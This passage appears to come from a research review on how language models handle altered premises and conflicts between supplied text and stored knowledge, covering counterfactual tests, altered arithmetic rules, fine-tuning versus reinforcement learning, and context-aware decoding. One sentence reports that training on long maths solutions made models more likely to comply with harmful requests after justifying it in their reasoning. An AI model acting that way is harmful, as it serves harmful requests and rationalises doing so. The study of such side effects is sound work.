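Film reviews test whether a model relies on the right words. An altered scenario often requires more, because the model has to apply the change and still use the rest of its knowledge. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

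The test used yes-or-no questions about causes. Each question gives the model a premise to assume, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o was also fine-tuned on 160 examples with step-by-step explanations. GPT-5 ran in its reasoning mode without fine-tuning, which OpenAI did not offer for it. The scores are approximate.

| What the premise does | Example | GPT-4o | GPT-4o after fine-tuning | GPT-5 |
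|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a known fact | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| Adds new information | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% | about 90% | 60–75% |
| Contradicts a known fact | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti to grow? | near 50% | slightly higher | near 50% |
| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | high | higher | almost 100% |

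Fine-tuning helped GPT-4o most when the premise added information that did not clearly conflict with its stored knowledge, and little when the premise contradicted that knowledge, which is the case closest to an altered riddle. Fine-tuning also made a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, worse at ignoring irrelevant premises.

The low scores on contradictory premises may be partly due to the questions. Someone who accepts that heavy rain makes deserts expand can still reasonably doubt that heavy rain is good for a cactus. Yamin and colleagues used a language model to generate the events and reported no human scores, so it is hard to tell how many of the answers marked wrong are reasonable.

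Their second experiment avoids this problem. They trained small transformers from scratch on an invented network of facts, in which every question has a definite answer. The models first learned the facts and how to combine two of them. Fine-tuning then gave them equal numbers of three kinds of question, which correspond to the following examples:

- If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? (Italy)
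- If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? (Spanish)
- If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? (France)

The answer to the first question already appears in its premise, so a model can get it right by copying, which the fine-tuned models quickly learned to do. They never did well on the third kind of question, where copying gives the wrong answer, "Canada", even though such questions made up a third of their training examples. General forgetting doesn't explain the failure, because the same models reached 100% on ordinary questions when fine-tuned to write out their intermediate steps.

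When the researchers instead mixed the altered questions into the first stage of training, accuracy on even the hardest of the three kinds approached 100%. The models reached that level faster when a special marker preceded each altered question. A plausible explanation is that a model still learning to retrieve facts can also learn when to override them, while a finished model has to change a method that already works.

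This is the strongest result for altered copies, but it comes from tiny models trained only on the invented facts. Yamin and colleagues also warn that such data can make a model worse at ordinary factual questions. A developer could not easily use this method to fix an existing commercial model, because it would mean repeating the first stage of training, which is by far the most expensive.

### Training on all the altered rules but one

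A direct way to check whether a model has learned a general habit is to leave one kind of change out of its training, then test it on that change. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine altered rules of arithmetic. One rule reverses the sign of every result, so 123 + 10 is −133. Another swaps two digits wherever they appear. If 1 and 2 are swapped, the same sum becomes 213 + 20, which is 233, and swapping the digits in the result gives 133, which is also the ordinary answer. Such coincidences are common enough that a model that ignores the altered rules scores about 20%.

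The prompt states that mathematical notation has changed, so there is no reason to treat the change as a misprint. It then gives solved examples from which the model must work out the rule. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on eight of the nine rules and tested it on the one they had left out. Accuracy rose by 31.3 points when the omitted rule was the reversed sign. It rose by only 0.4 points when the rule was to give the remainder after division by a fixed number, and fell by 25.5 points when it was to swap digits. Training on a single rule made the model worse at all the others.

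Even training on all nine rules did not reliably help with new questions. Accuracy rose by 55.1 points on questions with reversed signs but fell by 21.4 points on those with swapped digits. All the training examples came from one random seed, which may have limited details such as which digits were swapped. If so, the model could have learned one particular swap and applied it to test questions that used another.

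Stating the rule in the prompt worked much better for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 63.5% with the rule and no examples but 38.7% with 512 examples and no rule. GPT-5 scored 83.7% with the rule alone, 87.2% with 512 examples alone and 96.4% with both. An altered riddle states its change openly, which makes it easier than working out a hidden rule, so training might carry over better to altered riddles. GPT-5's scores also make it less likely that it did poorly on contradictory causes because it generally can't set aside what it knows.

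### Training on the form of a maths problem

Maths problems avoid the trouble with wrong labels because a program can calculate the new answer. In *AdaR*, Lai, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a large model turn each solved problem into a template, with blanks for the numbers, and a short program that calculates the answer. They filled the blanks with new numbers, each differing from the original by up to five times the original value, and ran the program.

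Several checks removed faulty problems. The template and the program had to use the same variables, and the program had to reproduce the original answer from the original numbers. A separate maths model also had to reach the same answer as the program on the new problem. The last check catches impossible questions, such as choosing 20 items from a set of 10.

The altered problems were then used for reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers. The main test was GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in school-level word problems. The table gives the percentage of right answers. All three models began with supervised fine-tuning on ordinary problems.

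| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning on ordinary problems | After reinforcement learning on altered problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.3 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 61.7 | 74.8 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 67.1 | 74.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score by 7 points with ordinary problems and by 15 with altered ones, so about half of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. For DeepSeekMath, the altered problems added less than 2 points. Qwen also did better on competition problems from MATH after training on altered problems (75.9%) than after training on ordinary ones (61.7%), so it had learned more than the particular templates.

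The type of training made a large difference. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen to imitate correct solutions to the altered problems, its score rose only from 74.3% to 76.5%. Imitation rewards a model for reproducing the steps of each solution. When a model is instead rewarded only for the right answer, it will rarely earn the reward by relying on remembered numbers, because the numbers have changed.

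Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, replaced the numbers with symbols. If Li is 12 and Jung is two years older, symbols stand in for 12 and 2. The model learns to write a solution with those symbols, and an equation solver then puts the numbers back. Training starts with imitation and then uses reinforcement learning that rewards both the right answer and a solution close to the correct formula.

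After training on altered copies, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on problems with new names and numbers rose from 87.7% to 90.2%, while its score on the 100 original problems fell from 95% to 91%. The gap shrank from about 7 points to 1, but more than half of that change came from the lower score on the originals. Results were similar on a larger set of 1,319 problems. The score rose from 84.1% to 89.1% on problems with altered numbers and from 76.3% to 82.3% on problems with an irrelevant sentence added. On the originals, it fell from 91.8% to 89.2%. A much smaller Qwen model improved on both original and altered problems.

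Imitation alone did even worse here than in AdaR. Without reinforcement learning, the 7B model scored 78.5% on the altered problems, about 9 points lower than with ordinary prompting. The full method raised the model's score on BBH, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 43.7% to 54.8%, but its scores on general knowledge hardly changed.

Both methods change the details of each problem but not how to solve it. This should help with the chameleon puzzle, where the multiples-of-three test gives the right answer for any numbers. It might not help with the surgeon riddle or the transfusion case, where the usual solution no longer applies after the change.

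Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances*, address that problem more directly by training models on when a rule applies. They observed that models tended to use Pythagoras' theorem whenever a question contained the words "right angle", even if the triangle's stated angle was not 90 degrees. Their training data therefore describe each theorem with its conditions, some counterexamples, and an explanation of how its terms match the parts of a problem.

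Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on ordinary solved problems lowered its score on a set of 500 competition problems from 30.6% to 23.4%, while training on theorems raised it to 39.4%. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, and Mistral 7B improved with both methods but more with theorems. The test problems are new problems of the usual kind, not variants of famous ones, so the scores support training on theorems as a way to teach maths. They don't measure whether the models became better at noticing changed conditions.

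### When does the training carry over?

Training strengthens any strategy that gets the altered copies right, even if it doesn't involve careful reading. When the copies vary the numbers, a model can solve every one by taking the numbers from the question and calculating, and few shortcuts work as well. That skill is also useful on problems outside the training set, which probably explains why it carried over. In the Paris questions, copying from the premise got many answers right early in training, and the models never fully recovered from learning to do this.

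A model trained on thousands of riddles in which the surgeon is the boy's father should therefore answer those riddles correctly, but there is little reason to expect it to notice that the parents in the transfusion case have agreed. It might even start answering "his father" to the original riddle, unless the training data include many originals and harmless rewordings with the usual answer.

Training on a broader mixture of changes is more likely to work, but the only convincing test is to leave an entire kind of change out of training and test the model on it, as O'Brien and colleagues did. Testing on new examples of the same kinds of change would make the training look more successful than it is. None of these studies trained a large model on variants of many famous riddles and dilemmas and then tested it on kinds of change that were absent from its training.

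## Does varying the instructions during training help?

Altered copies change the case a model has to judge, but a developer can also vary the instructions given with each case. If every training example has the same instructions, a model can learn the task without using them, and it may then respond the same way when they change.

### The claim that fine-tuning memorises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, blamed this kind of failure on the training method. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.) They trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards, using each once, to make 24. The training prompts included the rule that the jack, queen and king were each worth 10. The test prompts changed these values to 11, 12 and 13.

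Suppose the cards are J, 4, 5 and 5, and the target is 24. With J worth 10, the answer is 10 + 4 + 5 + 5. If the prompt makes J worth 7, that sum comes to 21, and a correct answer is 4 × (7 − 5 ÷ 5). A model trained only on J = 10 tends to play as if J were still worth 10.

Both training methods started from the same model, which had already received some supervised fine-tuning and solved 11.5% of hands under the new values. Further supervised fine-tuning lowered this to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The share of correct steps fell from 80.8% to 1.3% with supervised fine-tuning and rose to 91.8% with reinforcement learning.

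Supervised fine-tuning clearly did harm in both tasks. The benefit of reinforcement learning is less clear in the card game, where the model still failed on 85% of hands.

### A rule that never changed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and traced much of the failure to the prompt. They added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares of a grid. The models trained with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test prompt renamed the commands, using 1 for up and 2 for down, for example.

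Besides counting right answers, the researchers checked whether each response followed the new rule. In Sokoban, a response passed if it used one of the four new commands, even if the move was bad. Most responses passed early in training, but the rate then dropped quickly, except for Qwen in the card game, so the models could follow a new rule at first but lost that ability as they trained.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. Accuracy under new card values peaked early in supervised fine-tuning and then declined, while accuracy under the old values kept rising. A developer who tested only the old values would miss the decline. Reinforcement learning afterwards recovered some of the lost accuracy but generally did not raise it above the early peak.

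A wrong answer under a new rule could mean that the model ignored the rule, or that it followed the rule and made a mistake. To tell these apart, Lin and colleagues built "fake" environments, in which the prompt states the new rule but the scoring still uses the old one. The prompt might make J worth 7, while the scorer accepts only formulas in which J is 10. A model that follows the prompt will fail, while one that ignores the new rule will do about as well as it did under the old rule.

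Llama scored 68% in the fake card game, close to its 71% in the ordinary one. In fake Sokoban, Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%. A model can only get scores like these by playing competently under the old rule, so confusion or weak arithmetic could not have produced them.

Qwen scored 1% in the fake card game, so it was not using the old values there. It still solved only about a quarter of hands when the face cards were worth 5 or 7, compared with 61% when they were worth 10. Those errors must have another cause, perhaps difficulty with number combinations it had rarely practised.

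### Changing the rule from example to example

The fake environments show which rule a model used, but not why it ignored the new one. Lin and colleagues tested whether the unchanging prompt was the cause by varying it. In each Sokoban example, they replaced the four commands with random words and stated what each word meant. In the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards, such as 8 for all three, or 7, 8 and 9. This resembles counterfactual data augmentation, except that the instructions are edited. The same four cards can then need different formulas in different examples, so a model that ignores the rule will often be wrong.

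The table gives the success rate (%) of models trained on answers without any working. The score for renamed commands is the average over three sets of new names.

| Test | Qwen, fixed rule | Qwen, varied rules | Llama, fixed rule | Llama, varied rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, usual commands | 98 | 91 | 92 | 91 |
| Sokoban, renamed commands | 0 | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Sokoban, fake | 93 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
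| Cards, J, Q and K worth 10 | 61 | 78 | 71 | 82 |
| Cards, J, Q and K worth 5 | 23 | 71 | 0 | 64 |
| Cards, J, Q and K worth 7 | 25 | 70 | 0 | 72 |
| Cards, J, Q and K worth 11, 12 and 13 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Cards, fake | 1 | 0 | 68 | 0 |

Models trained on varied rules did very well with renamed commands and with face cards worth 5 or 7, and they lost little performance on the usual versions. Their scores in the fake environments fell to zero, as they should for models that follow the prompt. These models were also trained with supervised fine-tuning, so that method alone cannot explain why the earlier models ignored new rules.

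However, varied rules hardly helped when the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, the test Chu and colleagues used. No training example contained a number above 10. The models probably read the new rule and then failed at the unfamiliar arithmetic. So Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts resolve the original failure is too strong.

Another remedy keeps the prompts unchanged and penalises a model for moving far from its original weights or output probabilities. This is attractive because nobody has to guess which part of a prompt will change later. In Sokoban, the strongest penalty on the weights raised Llama's average on renamed commands from 0 to 59%, but lowered its score on the usual commands from 92% to 77%. In the card game, no penalty got Llama above 25% when the face cards were worth 7.

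### Adding worked reasoning

Most of the remaining failures in the card game disappeared when the training examples included worked reasoning. A model that has learned to write out its reasoning can try several combinations and discard those that don't make 24, instead of having to produce the right formula at once, as a model trained only on answers must.

Lin and colleagues took the reasoning steps from another model, Qwen3-8B, by sampling 16 responses to each question and keeping the correct ones. The next table compares models trained on these examples, under either fixed or varied rules, to models trained by reinforcement learning after brief supervised fine-tuning. The hardest Sokoban puzzles have two boxes and a larger grid, whereas all the training puzzles had one box and a small grid.

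| Test | Qwen, reasoning, fixed rule | Qwen, reasoning, varied rules | Qwen, reinforcement learning | Llama, reasoning, fixed rule | Llama, reasoning, varied rules | Llama, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, usual commands | 100 | 100 | 90 | 99 | 99 | 43 |
| Sokoban, renamed commands | 58 | 98 | 67 | 32 | 96 | 19 |
| Sokoban, hardest puzzles | 28 | 40 | 10 | 24 | 30 | 2 |
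| Cards, J, Q and K worth 10 | 95 | 96 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 92 |
| Cards, J, Q and K worth 7 | 90 | 93 | 87 | 93 | 93 | 83 |
| Cards, J, Q and K worth 11, 12 and 13 | 86 | 89 | 80 | 86 | 89 | 76 |
| Five cards | 26 | 29 | 22 | 18 | 23 | 37 |

In the card game, training on worked reasoning produced nearly all of this improvement even when the rule never changed. In Sokoban, worked reasoning was much less reliable without varied rules. Llama, for example, still succeeded 32% of the time in the fake environment, which means it sometimes kept using the old commands. Training with both reasoning and varied rules brought each model above 95% on renamed commands.

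This combination beat reinforcement learning on every test in the table except the five-card one, where Llama did better with reinforcement learning. But the comparison favours supervised fine-tuning in two ways. The worked examples came from a version of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on each game, and the researchers report no test of reinforcement learning with varied rules. Among the Qwen models trained with a fixed rule, reinforcement learning did somewhat better than supervised fine-tuning on renamed commands (67% against 58%) and slightly worse on changed card values.

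Llama's low score on renamed commands after reinforcement learning is weak evidence of inflexibility, because the model had not learned the ordinary game well either. Keeping the prompt fixed may also hurt reinforcement learning. *PrAg-PO* (2026) argues that training with a single prompt template can cause overfitting to that template, and instead samples from several templates when training on mathematical reasoning.

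### When does fine-tuning carry over?

Other studies also suggest that the choice of training data explains much of the difference between the two methods. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning usually gets more data. In their setup, it used eight attempts at each maths problem, while supervised fine-tuning used one correct solution. When they gave supervised fine-tuning the same number of attempts, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, Qwen2.5-7B did about equally well on general reasoning tests with either method. Supervised fine-tuning did better when 10% of the attempts came from a stronger model. The other 90% came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so here too supervised fine-tuning benefited from reinforcement learning.

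Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose a different explanation for models that also process images. They argue that reinforcement learning generalizes better because it in effect prioritizes training examples of medium difficulty.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful guide to when worked reasoning carries over, in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned models on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions and tested them on other subjects. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B had improved little outside maths, and some of its scores had fallen. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on a coding test and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

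The benefit also depended on the size of the model and the quality of the solutions. Training on the same data helped a 1.7B model little or not at all. Replacing the worked solutions with shorter human-written ones of mixed quality lowered Qwen3-14B's coding score to 20.4%, well below its score before training.

The benefit of longer training seems to conflict with the card game results, where longer training made models ignore new rules. A likely reason for the difference is that a model learns bare answers to one fixed task quickly, and further training only strengthens the habit, while long solutions take many passes to learn. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on worked maths solutions, and its average score on tests outside maths fell from a peak of 55.3% to 51.1% by the end of training.

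Training can improve a model's reasoning while making it worse at following instructions. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game. The model's coding score rose from 37.5% to 43.8%, but its score on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 64.2% to 61.3%. Training on long maths solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after justifying it in their written reasoning. Developers would therefore need to check instruction-following and safety separately, even when reasoning scores improve.

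### From card rules to familiar scenarios

Varying the instructions can also help in more practical tasks, such as calling functions, which are small programs that each come with a name and a description. A model that has learned to use a function called "fetch_data" to read from a database may choose any function with that name, even if its description gives a different purpose. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the names with random strings during training, so that the model had to use the descriptions. When the names in a test were also random, the resulting model lost much less accuracy than an existing one. Replacing more of the names slowed learning on the training task but improved results on a different collection of functions.

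The benefit may be small when names are not misleading. *ToolPRM* (2025), which applies the same technique to a model that guides function calls, reports an average gain of only 0.7 points on a standard test.

Varied instructions could also make a model overreact to harmless rewording, and some evidence suggests that training with a fixed instruction makes models less sensitive to it. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models with a single instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with paraphrases of that instruction. Training reduced the variation in scores between paraphrases by 54% to 71% in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but the 8B model showed no clear change.

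These models may have learned the task more thoroughly, or they may have come to ignore the instruction. Either would make them more consistent when the instruction is paraphrased, but a model that ignores its instruction would also miss a real change to the task. Choi did not test such changes. As with altered copies, the training should include both rewordings that keep the task the same and edits that change it.

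Lin and colleagues tested two games and two fairly small models, and reported each model at the point in training where its average test score was best, which makes all the results look somewhat better. The card game is also very different from the surgeon riddle. The prompts state the rule outright, and the researchers knew which part of the prompt would change. In a story such as the transfusion case, the changed fact could be anywhere, so practice at looking up card values may not help.

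The habit in the card game is also new. The models acquired it during fine-tuning unless the rules varied. A model has usually learned the surgeon riddle long before fine-tuning, so the training would have to weaken an existing habit. That proved harder in Yamin and colleagues' experiment with invented facts.

An older experiment comes closer to testing this. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models on prompts that contained several labelled examples, such as film reviews, but replaced labels like "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary ones like "foo" and "bar". The models had to work out from the examples what each label meant. The researchers then tested the models with the ordinary labels swapped, so that good reviews counted as "negative", which the training had never included. To answer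 correctly, a model had to follow the examples rather than the usual meaning of the words.

Accuracy on the swapped labels rose by 26.5 points for the smallest model and 34.0 for the largest. But the models had started far below chance, and on average they ended up not significantly better than guessing. On prompts with instructions and normal labels, the smallest model lost about 6 points, while the largest gained 2. The training made the models rely less on the labels' usual meanings, even though it did not include swapped labels, but they still did not follow the new meanings reliably.

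## Can a model be made to put the text it is given above what it remembers?

Symbol tuning made models rely less on the usual meanings of a few labels. A broader aim is to make a model follow the context over its stored knowledge on any subject where the two conflict. To do this, researchers have tried training models on suitable passages, changing how a model chooses each word, and adjusting the numbers inside a model while it runs.

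Nearly all of this work uses single facts, so a method that works when the text gives a false capital for a country may still fail on the surgeon riddle or the chameleon puzzle, where the text conflicts with a whole remembered solution.

### Training on swapped answers

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues introduced the standard way of making a text conflict with what a model remembers. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes how a researcher takes a question whose answer is a name, finds the document that supports the answer, and replaces the name in it with a random one. A model given the altered document should answer with the new name. The resulting test, NQ-Swap, is still in use, and developers can train models on examples made the same way.

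Random swaps are easy to make, but the rest of the document may still describe the original person. In *COFFEQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) had GPT-4o-mini make more careful edits. It picked a new answer of the same type (a person for a person, a date for a date), then changed the passage as little as possible to support that answer.

A filter removed edits that did not work. For each edited passage, the researchers calculated

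difficulty = (loss with the passage ÷ loss without it) ÷ (agreement + a small constant).

The losses measure how badly a large model predicts the new answer. If its loss is 5 without the passage and 0.5 with it, the ratio is 0.1, so the passage makes the answer much easier to predict. A ratio near 1 would mean the passage barely helps. Agreement measures how closely the large model's own answer matches the intended one. The filter kept only passages with a low difficulty score.

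Kehelella and Dutta mainly wanted to train a small model to imitate a large one using only 16 to 256 examples. They trained models either on original passages alone or on the same total number of passages, half of them edited copies. On test passages with randomly swapped answers, training with edited copies raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, from 66.7 to 69.6 for a small T5 model and from 49.2 to 53.6 for a small Qwen2.5 model.

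On ordinary passages, the scores rose from 66.4 to 69.3 and from 66.2 to 67.7. T5 gained just as much when nothing had been swapped, which suggests it improved at reading passages in general. Only Qwen2.5 gained noticeably more on the swapped passages. The swapped test also uses much the same kind of edit as the training, so it does not show how the models would handle other kinds of conflict.

### Training with the passage always present

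Many instruction-tuning examples have no supporting text, so *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) proposes adding it with a method called CINGS. The developer puts a relevant passage just before each response and calculates the loss only on the response, so the model learns to use the passage without learning to reproduce it.

The researchers trained three models this way on 29,000 examples and compared them with models given ordinary instruction tuning on the same amount of data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a set of questions with conflicting passages, and the average score on 11 tests, including that set.

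| Model | Conflicting passages, ordinary tuning | Conflicting passages, CINGS | Average of 11 tests, ordinary tuning | Average of 11 tests, CINGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 | 75.1 | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 72.3 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 71.0 | 60.2 | 66.5 |

The gains of 12 to 21 points on conflicting passages are much larger than those from COFFEQA's edits, though the models and tests differ. Scores on eight tests of general language understanding hardly changed (68.4 against 68.2).

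Without a passage, CINGS models did about as well as ordinary ones or worse. The researchers suspect that the models had gradually forgotten some of what they had learned. When the researchers calculated the loss on the passage as well, the model recalled more without a passage but made less use of one when it was provided. They suggest using a CINGS model when a passage is available and an ordinary model when it isn't.

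None of this required training on contradictions. Llama 2 averaged 59.2 after training on passages that mostly agreed with its stored knowledge, 53.6 with passages that contradicted it, and 49.1 with invented facts. Most of the 11 tests do not involve deliberate conflicts, so these averages do not show which training data worked best when the passage contradicted the model's stored knowledge. For the same reason, the apparent clash with Goyal and colleagues' finding, that training on examples a model can answer from memory weakens its reliance on the context, may not be a real conflict.

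A developer could also use preference training, which gives the model two responses to the same question and makes the better one more likely. To strengthen reliance on the passage, the better response in each pair would have to be the one that follows the passage. FactTune, a preference training method, instead favours factually correct responses, so when a passage is false, it favours the remembered answer. CINGS did better than FactTune on the 11 tests, but this is little evidence of how well preference training could work when the passage and the model's memory conflict.

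### Subtracting what the model would have said anyway

Context-aware decoding leaves the weights alone. Shi and colleagues run the model twice for every word, once with the context and once without it. Each run gives every possible next word a score, which the model would normally turn directly into a probability. The method combines the two scores:

score = (1 + α) × score with context − α × score without context.

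The number α sets the strength, and α = 0 is ordinary decoding. The table uses invented scores for a case with only two possible answers, the remembered one and the one stated in the context.

| | With context (α = 0) | Without context | Combined, α = 0.5 | Combined, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered answer | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Stated answer | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Probability of stated answer | 38% | 8% | 62% | 82% |

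The context raises the stated answer's score by 1.0 and lowers the remembered answer's by 1.0, but the remembered answer still scores slightly higher. At α = 1, the method applies the same shift again.

In terms of the earlier odds argument, context-aware decoding raises the weight of the changed words to the power 1 + α. In that example, a weight of 20 could not overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against the right answer. With α = 1, the weight becomes 20 × 20 = 400, so the odds are 400 to 99 in favor of the right answer, a probability of about 80%.

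Shi and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, which uses swapped names, and on MemoTrap, where the model must complete a proverb with a changed ending. In one MemoTrap item, the model must write a quote that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early". LLaMA-30B's score rose from 25.8% to 50.6% on MemoTrap and from 9.6% to 37.7% on NQ-Swap. FLAN-T5 11B, an instruction-tuned model, already scored 82.0% and 73.0%, and gained only 6.7 and 4.1 points. On the unswapped questions, LLaMA-30B improved by about 10 points and FLAN-T5 lost 3.

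### Later tests of the method

Adaptive versions are meant to apply a strong correction only where it is needed. AdaCAD sets α for each word based on how much the two runs' probabilities differ. COIECD treats words differently if they seem to be part of a conflict. CoCoA combines several signals, including how concentrated the probabilities are.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested all of them on four open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B). They first asked each model every question in three wordings, without any context, to find out what it could already answer. Then they supplied either a correct passage or one with the answer replaced. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the true answer, averaged across the four models. ARR is their own method.

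| Decoding method | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82 | 82 | 3 |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 46 | 39 | 0.4 |
| COIECD | 65 | 62 | 1 |
| AdaCAD | 77 | 77 | 2 |
| CoCoA | 48 | 45 | 1 |
| ARR | 83 | 85 | 22 |

The first column shows the situation the method was designed for, and even there ordinary decoding beat all four earlier methods. These models already followed the passage most of the time, so there was much less to gain than with LLaMA-30B, which had almost always ignored the swapped names.

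The correction also distorted the wording of the answers. Llama 3 kept writing after it had given the right answer, Qwen2.5 stopped too soon, giving "Alexander" instead of "Alexander Fleming", and Mistral produced rows of underscores. Exact-match scoring counts all of these as failures, which exaggerates the damage. But Llama 3's word-overlap score in the first column also fell, from 70.8 to 41.1, so strict scoring doesn't explain the whole problem.

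Context-aware decoding can cause errors even when the passage and the model's memory agree. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The correct answer, Michael Gambon, was in both the passage and the model's memory, but context-aware decoding and two of its adaptive versions answered "Richard Harris". This can happen because the formula favors answers that the passage makes more likely, even if they were never the best answer. For example, if Gambon scores 4 with the passage and 5 without it, while Harris scores 2.5 and 1, then at α = 1 Gambon ends up with 3 and Harris with 4.

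Other results are more mixed. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, tested instruction-tuned models on passages that contradicted stored facts. On one of their datasets, context-aware decoding raised Llama 3.1 8B from 67.8% to 72.6% and Qwen2.5 7B from 75.2% to 78.6%, but lowered Mistral 7B from 67.6% to 63.6%. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) reports that context-aware decoding did 13.6% worse on average than ordinary decoding where there was no conflict. To fix this, the paper proposes using ordinary decoding for questions that show little sign of conflict and applying a correction only to the rest.

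### Knowing that the sources disagree, but not which is right

The last column of the table shows a separate problem. When the passage was false, every method except ARR almost always repeated the error or gave another wrong answer, even though the models had known the truth.

Adapting α to the size of the disagreement does not help with this. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of facts in which the answer was wrong and recorded how strongly AdaCAD corrected. The correction averaged 0.375 when the model would have been right on its own and 0.367 when it would have been wrong. The disagreement is about as large whichever source is mistaken, so its size cannot show which one to trust.

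They then looked at 267 cases in which the model knew the answer and the supplied facts were wrong. The model gave a wrong answer in 20% of these cases with ordinary decoding, 48% with context-aware decoding and 70% with AdaCAD. With each method, it gave the right answer in 11% to 13% of cases and declined to answer in the rest, so context-aware decoding and AdaCAD had mainly turned refusals into wrong answers. When the supplied facts were right, AdaCAD had the best score of any method they tried.

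ARR, the method of Jiang and colleagues, allows α to be negative, which moves the answer back towards stored knowledge. With the invented scores used earlier, α = −0.5 gives the remembered answer a score of 2.5 and the stated answer 1.0, and the stated answer's probability falls to 18%. ARR compares how confident the model is in its top choice with and without the context, and shifts the answer towards the more confident run. This raised accuracy with false passages from 3% to 22%, with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. Most answers with false passages were still wrong because a fluent false passage can also make a model confident.

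Tao and Agrawal's method usually chooses between the two runs instead of blending them. If the runs nearly agree and the one without context is confident, the method uses that one. Otherwise it normally uses the run with context, and it blends the two for only 1% to 2% of word fragments. Removing the blend hardly changed the results, which suggests that which run is chosen matters more than how the runs are mixed. But choosing the right run is still difficult. On 100 questions with misleading passages, Llama 3.1 8B was right 50% of the time without the passage, 29% with it, and 31% with their method.

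All of these methods run the model twice and need the scores it gives to individual words. A model's developer can do this, but most users of a commercial chatbot cannot.

### Setting a direction inside the network

Earlier experiments changed a model's answers by removing or adjusting memory heads and context heads. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked instead for a single quantity inside the model that determines whether it answers from the given text or from memory.

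They began with pairs of prompts with the same false statement and question but opposite instructions. One prompt told the model to ignore the context and the other told it to use only the context. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B until it followed both instructions reliably. Then they copied attention layer outputs from the run on one prompt into the run on the other, and found that the outputs of layers 12 to 16 were enough to switch the answer.

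The list of numbers that a model holds for the current word can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers can search that space for a direction that encodes the choice between context and memory. Minder and colleagues started with a trial direction at layer 16. They took the component along that direction from one run and substituted it into a second run, leaving everything else unchanged. They then adjusted the direction, keeping the model's weights fixed, until the substitution was as effective as possible at making the second run produce the first run's answer.

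To steer the model, they removed the instruction from the prompt and set the position along the direction by hand:

new list = old list − its part along the direction + c × the direction.

The experiments used c = 6 to make the model follow the context and c = −6 to make it use stored knowledge. If the prompt says that the capital of France is London, the model should answer "London" at c = 6 and "Paris" at c = −6.

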